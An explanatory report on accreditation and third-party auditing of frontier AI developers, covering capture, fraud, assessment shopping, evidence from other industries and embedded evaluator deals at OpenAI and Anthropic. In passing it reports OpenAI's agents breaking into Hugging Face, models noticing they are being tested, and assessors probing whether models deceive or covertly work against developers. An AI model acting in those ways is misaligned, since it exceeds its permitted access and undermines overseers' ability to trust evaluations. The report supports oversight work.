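# Accreditation and third-party auditing of frontier AI systems: capture, fraud and loss of credibility

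## Who assesses frontier AI, and who oversees the assessors

In third-party assessment of frontier AI, outside organisations check what AI companies claim about the safety of their models and about their own conduct. Frontier AI developers, or "developers" for short, are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. An assessor is any outside body that evaluates, audits or certifies a developer, its models or its practices.

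Users, insurers and ministers cannot inspect a developer's work themselves. Much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would help people build one. The rest takes expertise to interpret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies in other industries have a patchy record of checking their own work.

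Outside assessment, though, requires the public to trust the assessor instead of the developer, and assessors fail too. Some lack the skill, some come to serve the company they assess, with or without a bribe (called "capture" here), and a few sign for assessments they never carried out. Each exposed failure also makes honest assessors harder to believe. Older industries have long had these problems, and they usually respond by having another body oversee the assessor.

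### The chain of trust

A shopper wants an electric kettle that will not give her a shock, but she cannot test one herself. A committee of engineers, the standard-setter, specifies how much current a safe kettle may leak, how hot its handle may get, and what must happen when it boils dry. A laboratory tests sample kettles against those requirements, and if they pass, the manufacturer prints a mark on the box. An accreditation body does not test kettles, but checks the laboratory's instruments, the training of its staff, and whether anyone at the manufacturer can put pressure on them. If it withdraws its approval, manufacturers have little reason to keep buying the laboratory's tests. The shopper sees the mark but has probably never heard of the committee, the laboratory or the accreditation body.

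An accreditation body's authority may come from a government, from contracts or from market acceptance, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. Accreditation bodies also check one another. Since 1 January 2026 they have had one organisation at the top, Global ACI. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures' *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes it as the single international authority on accrediting laboratories and certifiers. Global ACI (2026) runs a mutual recognition arrangement, so that a report from an accredited laboratory in one country counts in another. The chain of oversight ends with this association, which is made up largely of accreditation bodies.

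"Third-party" has a precise meaning in this system. A manufacturer that tests its own kettles makes a first-party check. A department store that tests them before stocking them makes a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check must come from a body that is independent of the manufacturer and has no such interest. Under ISO/IEC rules, a check is still first-party if a company brings in an outside consultant but controls the work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sets out three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model afresh by different methods, and lending expertise or staff to the developer's internal team. Lending staff may be useful, but the result is a first-party check if the developer directs the work.

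### What each kind of check can vouch for

People in AI use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. But how much a reader should conclude from a pass depends on which of the three the system passed.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. The tester gives the model questions or staged scenarios and scores its responses. The result applies only to the model version, prompts, tools and tasks the tester used. The score does not show whether the developer acted on the result.

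An audit checks a company's claims or practices against criteria set in advance, using evidence the public cannot see. An auditor might ask whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, who had the power to stop a release, and how well the company guards its models against theft. Model evaluations can be part of the evidence. How far the auditor can vouch for her findings depends on how much she had to take on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express this. At the lower levels she relies heavily on information the company provides, and at the highest she can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best work of 2025 at level 1, including the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit assessor, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. On that account, no auditor of a frontier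 developer could honestly promise that the company had not deceived her. Financial auditors face a similar difficulty, because the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, while the auditors claim much less.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, which covers every object of assessment except the assessors themselves. A certificate can be no better than the standard behind it. If the standard for kettles doesn't cover boiling dry, a certified kettle can still start a fire. A certificate can also go out of date, which is a much bigger problem for AI than for kettles because developers keep changing their models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about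 a model may become misleading within days or weeks.

Accreditation formally demonstrates an assessing body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities, according to the ISO/IEC wording given in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*. The accreditation body does not vouch for the products a laboratory tests, and an accredited laboratory can still misjudge one. Accreditation also covers only the activities for which the assessor has shown competence. A laboratory accredited to test kettles is not accredited to test toys, and an AI assessor that proved its competence in cybersecurity tests would still have to prove it in biology tests.

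The same ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes "verification", which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from "validation", which confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible. This distinction is awkward for AI because the claim that a model is safe to release is about the future. An assessor can verify that a developer ran certain tests before release, but can confirm only that the safety claim is plausible.

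### Which links exist in AI

| Link in the chain | Kettles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Engineers' committee with an agreed product standard | Partial: voluntary guidance, and developers' own safety policies |
| Accreditation body | Inspects the laboratory and can withdraw approval | None dedicated to frontier AI |
| Assessor | Accredited laboratory | A few dozen organisations |
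| Assessed company | Manufacturer that wants the mark | A handful of developers, mostly taking part by choice |
| Person who relies on the result | Shopper who reads the mark | Users, insurers, investors and officials, often reading the developer's own summary |

Assessors are the fastest-growing part of this system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on "independent verification organizations". The best known assessors are specialist research groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far AI systems can act on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Transluce, a non-profit, studies how AI systems behave and builds tools for examining them. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Commercial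 firms are also entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published guidance for outside assessors in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

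Assessors of frontier AI have very little oversight. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. Neither existed. The nearest substitute is a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which assessors answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. These disclosures are useful, but an accreditation body would investigate for itself. Six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but without an accreditation body it is largely up to the companies to decide who qualifies.

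Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain experts and to keep up with the industry, and that giving the whole job to the state would concentrate power over AI in one place. They also think a purely private system would be inadequate, because somebody has to set minimum requirements and punish negligence. The argument is reasonable, but an overseer needs much the same scarce expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one, so the shortage of experts is a problem for government overseers as well as government auditors.

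### Finding a breach and reporting it

Economists who study company accounts had to work out what makes an assessor good long before AI. Most of them still start from the definition of audit quality that DeAngelo proposed in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes it as the joint probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting, which is broader but gives less idea of what to repair when an audit fails.

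Written out, DeAngelo's definition is a product:

P(breach reported) = P(breach found) × P(breach reported, once found)

In AI, a breach would be any point where a developer's safety claim is false or a promised safeguard is missing. Suppose an assessor finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those it finds. Of every 100 breaches, it reports 40. The public never hears of the other 60, because the assessor missed 20 and kept quiet about 40. Better instruments that found every breach would raise the number reported only to 50, whereas reporting 90% of findings with the present instruments would raise it to 72.

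By the same figures, a pass from this assessor is only weak evidence that a safety claim is true. If 20 of 100 claims are false and the assessor never raises a false alarm, it reports 8 of the false claims and passes the other 12 along with the 80 true ones. So 12 of the 92 passes, or 13%, are wrong. A reader who knew nothing about the assessment would have put the risk of a false claim at 20%.

Lack of skill or access lowers the chance of finding a breach, even when the testers are honest. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. Capture mainly lowers the chance of reporting a breach, since an assessor that hopes for the next contract, or for early access to the next model, has a reason to call a serious finding minor. Capture can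 also lower the chance of finding a breach, because an assessor that would rather not report one can agree to a test too narrow to find it.

Outsiders can tell only roughly what share of breaches an assessor reports, and they can't see whether it missed the rest or withheld them. An assessor that finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those it finds will report 40 in 100, and so will one that finds 50% and reports 80% of those. The first needs more independence from its clients, while the second needs training or better access.

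### Four causes of a wrong pass

A kettle laboratory can pass a dangerous product through honest error, when a competent technician follows the accepted method but the sample happens to contain only good kettles. AI models give different answers from one run to the next, so a sound test can miss a rare behaviour in the same way. A competent assessor who is deceived by the developer has also made an honest error, even though the developer acted dishonestly.

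An assessor who lacks skill may fail at elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model until it shows what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without good elicitation, testers may seriously misjudge a model's abilities. For example, an unskilled tester might conclude that a model cannot plan a cyberattack when she has shown only that she could not get it to do so.

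In a case of capture, a technician measures a leak above the limit, but her manager, swayed by the customer's importance, decides that it is within tolerance and may sincerely believe so. Fraud requires someone to knowingly sign a false report or report a test that nobody ran.

All four produce the same certificate. A second laboratory that repeats the test may show that the pass was wrong, but it will seldom show why. An investigator needs the first laboratory's notes and correspondence to tell capture from honest error. The distinction matters because punishments suited to fraud will mostly teach assessors to write vaguer reports if they are applied to honest error.

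### Why bad AI assessors are hard to spot

A laboratory that passes unsafe kettles gets found out, because anyone competent can repeat the test against a settled standard and dangerous kettles hurt people fairly soon. AI assessment has few such checks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are difficult to compare. The network's guidance fills part of the gap, but it covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, though many of the worrying questions concern these areas.

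Assessors of frontier AI also have few developers on which to build a record, and the harms may come late. The assessor in the earlier example lets 60% of breaches through. If it assesses ten models a year and two have a breach, it will wrongly pass 1.2 of them on average. If one wrong pass in ten leads to visible harm within the year, the public will see a failure about once in eight years. At the same rates, a laboratory testing a thousand kettle designs a year would produce a dozen visible failures annually. These figures are invented, but most others would also produce a large gap, because it comes from the number of assessments.

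Even skilled and honest assessors have weak tests to work with. Evaluators worry about construct validity (whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology) and external validity (whether results carry over from the test setting to the world). Models may have seen the test questions in training, and some tests are so easy that all the leading models score alike. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. Models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe that nobody is watching.

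Evaluations are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts them among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen himself thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But when a model passes and later misbehaves, a bad assessor can blame the state of the science, and outsiders will have trouble showing that the assessor was at fault.

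## Payment and selection by the company being assessed

A kettle manufacturer usually chooses its own test laboratory and pays for the tests. Suppose several competent, honest laboratories compete for this work, but some interpret the standard more strictly than others. If manufacturers send each new model to the laboratory that gave them the least trouble last time, the lenient laboratories grow and the strict ones lose work. Certificates become easier to get, even though no laboratory has changed how it interprets the standard.

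When managers at the strict laboratories see this happening, they start to judge more leniently. Most assessments involve decisions with no single right answer. Someone testing an AI model has to decide how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous skill, whether one alarming run in fifty is a finding or a fluke, and whether to report it in the summary or an appendix. An assessor that wants its contract renewed can favour the client in each of these decisions and still defend it.

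### When honesty pays

Reputation works against leniency, because customers have little use for a certificate from a laboratory known for false passes. A simple model compares the two pressures. Let p be the assessor's yearly profit, g its gain from one false pass, and q the chance that outsiders catch the false pass and take away all its future business. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Honesty pays only if

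g ≤ q × d × p / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the assessor's expected loss from cheating. If p = $1 million, d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a profit of $1 million every year, starting next year, is worth $9 million today. A one-in-ten chance of losing it is an expected loss of $0.9 million, so the assessor would cheat for a gain of $1 million but not for $0.8 million. The threshold is the same for an assessor that plans to cheat every year, because the gain and the risk both repeat.

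These figures are invented for illustration, and so are the variations below.

| Change from the starting case | Threshold for g |
|---|---|
| None | $0.90 million |
| Outsiders catch half of false passes | $4.50 million |
| Outsiders catch 2% of false passes | $0.18 million |
| Competition halves the assessor's profit | $0.45 million |
| Harm, and so exposure, comes five years later | $0.53 million |
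| Harm comes ten years later | $0.31 million |
| 2% caught, half the profit and a five-year delay together | $0.05 million |

The assessor keeps earning until the harm appears, so a longer delay makes a false pass more profitable. In the last row, a modest follow-on contract would make a false pass worthwhile.

A false pass often lets the assessor keep a client it would otherwise lose. Suppose the assessor earns its profit equally from n clients, and any client it fails leaves for good. An honest fail then costs the assessor 1/n of its future profits, while a false pass costs it, on average, a fraction q of those profits. Honesty pays only if 1/n is no larger than q. If outsiders catch one false pass in ten, and exposure costs the assessor all its future profits, it needs at least ten clients. If clients leave only half the time after a fail, it needs five. DeAngelo's 1981 paper on auditors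 uses similar reasoning to argue for large accounting firms, since a firm with many clients has more to lose from exposure than any one of them can offer.

### Why honest certification is expensive

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out what this kind of condition implies for an assessor's fees. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one product, which is equally likely to be worth anything between nothing and, say, $100. Only the producer knows its value. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average, $50, for every product. A certifier charges a fee to discover the true value and announce it. Producers of good products pay the fee, and the others sell uncertified.

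The certifier can also offer to certify any product as worth $100 in return for a bribe. Buyers learn a product's true value after using it, and if the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again. Strausz therefore sets q at 1, the most favourable case for reputation. Producers of poor products pay the largest bribes, because they would get $100 with a false certificate and much less without one.

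The certifier refuses these bribes only if its honest business is profitable enough to be worth keeping. If inspection costs nothing, the certifier gets the full value of any bribe, and d is again 0.9, Strausz's formula gives about $13 as the lowest fee that keeps the certifier honest. Competition would normally push the fee down to the cost of the work, which is zero here. But buyers who understood the certifier's position would ignore a certificate sold for even $5, because at that fee the certifier's future honest profits are worth about $40, and a producer of a poor product would offer it as much as $95.

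The necessary fee can exceed the $25 that a monopolist would choose if honesty were not in doubt. A higher fee leaves more decent products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified goods and so makes a false certificate worth less to someone selling a poor product. With these figures, though, the necessary fee exceeds $25 only if d is between about 0.854 and 0.857. The finding that cheap certification is suspect is more robust.

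Strausz also finds that honest certification tends towards monopoly. A certifier can take only one producer's bribe at a time, but if exposed it loses every producer's future business. If it shares the market equally with a rival, it has half as much to lose, but the bribe is just as large. At d = 0.9, no fee would keep either certifier honest. In the model, certifiers undercut one another down to the lowest fee compatible with honesty, and at that fee the market can support only one of them.

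The same reasoning explains why anyone would use an outside certifier. If ten producers take turns selling, each sells so rarely that its reputation is worth protecting only if d is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten can stay honest with d as low as 0.854.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an American law passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, separated auditing from consulting. Strausz argued that this might make capture worse, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose if it is caught. But consulting fees can also reward leniency. Income that depends on one client's goodwill raises g, and it encourages honesty only to the extent that the auditor would lose it if exposed. The consulting that Enron bought from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, probably did more to raise g than to encourage honesty.

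Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier is harder to capture if it publishes less precise results, because this limits the bribes producers will pay. A bare pass or fail may therefore be safer against capture than a detailed grade, but it gives outsiders less to check, which lowers q.

### Assessment shopping

A company can exploit a choice of assessors even when all of them are honest. In assessment shopping, it hires the assessor it expects to be most lenient, or hires several and publishes only the best result. Suppose a model is unsafe and each honest assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. A company that quietly hires three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting a wrong pass. If each assessor's chance of a mistake were 2%, hiring three would raise the chance of a wrong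 pass only to about 6%. Shopping helps a company most when the model is hard to judge, because competent assessors are then more likely to disagree.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this for credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default and usually charge the borrower for the rating. According to the summary in Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), more complex assets lead to more shopping and to a systematic bias in the ratings that investors see. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model (2012), agencies inflate ratings more readily when more investors take them at face value. In both models, competition between agencies makes the problem worse.

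Frontier AI models are hard to assess, and many readers see only the developer's summary. An investor in 2006 could at least compare a bond's credit rating with its market price.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's entry

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating, and many American officials and investors wanted more competition. Fitch, a smaller rival, provided some as it grew quickly after a merger in 1997. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and Standard & Poor's behaved across industries with different levels of competition from Fitch.

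The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics. The older agencies' ratings also became worse at explaining bond prices. The largest difference was in predicting default. In one of the statistical models, firms that the agencies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms they rated "investment grade" where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

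Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate essentially every corporate bond publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile, which corresponds to a fall in p in the honesty condition.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, however, and it might have grown fastest where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this and found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from government ratings between 2000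 and 2016 is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. The paper also reports that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

The credit-rating evidence therefore makes it plausible that competition lowers quality, but doesn't settle the matter. Car inspections provide a cleaner test.

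### Emissions testers in New York

New York State requires regular vehicle emissions tests and licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to perform them. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere between 2007 and 2010, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 facilities carried out in those years.

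Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised its pass rate by slightly under 0.1 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year of the test. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means garages passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Areas with many garages might have better mechanics or cars in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should have no effect. Some 442 facilities tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or university, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch garages, and competition did not raise their cars' pass rates either. Competition also had little effect on cars from 2001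 onwards, for which stricter rules made the result harder to manipulate. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all three results.

New garages responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. But they were stricter than established garages when they had no rivals nearby. A new assessor in a crowded market has few customers and poor odds of survival (40% of new facilities stopped testing within a year), so the prospect of future profits gives it little reason to be careful.

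The garages were protecting their repair business rather than the test fee. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and they took their repair business elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year in service and repairs for a four-year-old Jeep. Leniency was mainly the business's decision, and the inspectors went along with it. They mostly earned hourly wages and seldom took bribes, and earlier research had found that inspectors who changed jobs adjusted to the pass rate of their new employer.

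Competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more competitor adds about one percentage point, and the average facility had fewer than two nearby. A garage with no close rival still wants to keep its customers, so even a monopoly assessor would probably remain too lenient if the companies it assessed chose and paid it.

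### Factory auditors

Neither of these studies compared different payers, because the issuer or the driver normally paid. Audits of factories in global supply chains allow that comparison. Large brands use outside auditors to check their suppliers for breaches of a code of conduct, and either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. In their 2021 summary of the study, they report that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid, when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, or when the team was all male, less experienced or less trained. Training probably matters most for which violations an auditor finds, while payment probably matters most for which ones she reports. Familiarity with the supplier could affect either.

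This study was observational, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. Some may have fewer violations, and a repeat visit may find fewer because the supplier fixed what the previous one found. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids this problem. Pollution auditors there reported more truthfully when they were paid from a central pool and the factory had no say in choosing them. The experiment changed several things at once, but its result makes it less likely that the supply-chain figures merely reflect real differences in violations.

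### When reputation is enough

Many economists think these dangers are overstated. Strausz himself remarks that capture is relatively rare in practice and that certifiers generally seem able to resist it. Rating agency executives said for years that they valued their track record above revenue. A 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison found that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002, and Becker and Milbourn call the study strong evidence. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay. They attribute the remaining distortion to buyers' freedom to withhold the ratings they buy, and argue that regulators' reliance on ratings did more harm than the method of payment.

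Competition can also help. When a second agency started rating insurance companies, the content of the ratings improved, according to one study that Becker and Milbourn cite. Another found that competition had good effects on equity analysts, who forecast company results. The investors who use these forecasts indirectly pay the analysts, and the analysts' mistakes become visible within months, whereas a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating.

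*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the rating agencies' defence that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. In the paper's model, reputation is enough only if a sufficiently large part of an agency's income comes from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. This is a reason to be careful about excusing a respected assessor from scrutiny.

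The protection may also weaken in a boom. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model predicts less accurate ratings when fees are high, defaults on rated securities are rare and skilled analysts are hard to keep, because all three affect the value of a reputation. AI assessment in 2026 has at least a shortage of skilled people and an influx of new money.

Reputation is most likely to keep an assessor honest when the assessor has many clients, none of them indispensable, and when its errors come to light quickly and lose it business well beyond the client concerned. Testers of ordinary consumer goods may often meet these conditions, but assessors of frontier AI seldom do. Suppose an assessor works equally for five developers, would lose any developer it failed, and would lose all five if it were caught giving a false pass. It has reason to be honest only if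 outsiders catch at least one false pass in five, and few people could honestly claim that they catch that many.

### Who pays the assessors of AI

Payment arrangements for AI assessors vary widely. METR is funded by contributions, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 review of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026). That month, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in half a year, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR can therefore afford to refuse developers' fees, though relying on donors has its own complications.

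Anthropic pays for the evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, who will work inside Anthropic. It said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

| Work | Who pays |
|---|---|
| METR's review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | METR, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic, directly |
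| Trials of embedded evaluation by METR and other non-profits, under discussion with Anthropic | The non-profits, from their own funds |
| OpenAI's planned external assessors | Terms not announced when CNBC reported; OpenAI was finalising contracts |

A wide client base helps keep an assessor honest only if exposure of a bad assessment would also cost it its other clients. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's fee without much trouble, but a company that hires it to reorganise payroll may not care much whether Faculty misjudged a language model. The relevant business may be the much smaller one of assessing AI, which has few clients. The staff on the contract may also think more about getting their own unit's contract renewed than about the parent company's accounts.

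In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on developers, and that an assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from just one. They propose that a common fund choose and pay the assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that, without government oversight, assessors could become beholden to developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, so Freedman has an interest in this claim being accepted, but the evidence from car inspections supports it.

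Non-profit status may help keep a certifier honest. In *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, a model of environmental labels, Mahenc finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about social welfare than about profit. This condition is stricter than Strausz's, which allows a profit-seeking certifier to be honest if the fee is high enough. Neither model includes a non-profit that charges no fee but still depends on the company for access.

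A developer can still choose not to invite back an assessor that refuses payment, and an assessor of frontier models has little to offer its donors or staff without access to those models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, quotes assessors as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but the honesty condition would predict this worry. Future access belongs in g alongside future fees, and it may be nearly all of g for an assessor that takes no fees.

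## Control over access, scope and publication

Even an assessor that takes no money from an AI developer has to ask it for access to an unreleased model or the records of its training. A laboratory that tests kettles doesn't depend on the manufacturer in this way, because it can buy a kettle in a shop. By controlling access, the AI developer can decide what the assessor sees, which question it answers, whom it may speak to, what it may publish and whether it may come back, all without paying anyone.

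To see what they do to the quality of an audit, it helps to split the chance of finding a breach into two parts:

P(breach reported) = P(breach within reach) × P(found, if within reach) × P(reported, once found)

Suppose a developer has 100 breaches, and an assessor finds and reports 80% of those within its reach. If the assessor can look anywhere, it reports 80. If the developer opens a random quarter of its work, the assessor reports about 20. If the developer knows roughly where its problems are and steers the assessor to an area with only 5 breaches, the assessor reports 4. In this invented example, the assessor is equally skilled and honest in all three cases.

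### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR took no payment. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, or at most 18 person-days.

They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They conceded in their report that the agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". That seems fair, although the public did get an account of the incident from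 someone other than OpenAI, along with a frank description of that account's weaknesses.

### The pledge and the agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

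Until recently, assessors mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in those procedures.

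On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

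| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
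| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who sets out these terms in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI directs that work, it would be a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definitions.

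The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Two of the assessors, Transluce and Apollo, have described the limits. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another.

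OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. But the accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

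In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to a six-person team from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls this exactly the oversight that people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomes it, but says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Anthropic has promised similar access to Accenture's evaluators, though it acknowledges that the standards for access and reporting are unsettled. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable terms.

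### What the assessor may see

"Access" can mean anything from using a chat window to inspecting the full contents of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that developers and assessors can at least describe what they have agreed.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
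|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the assessor sends prompts and reads the responses | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the assessor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the assessor sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

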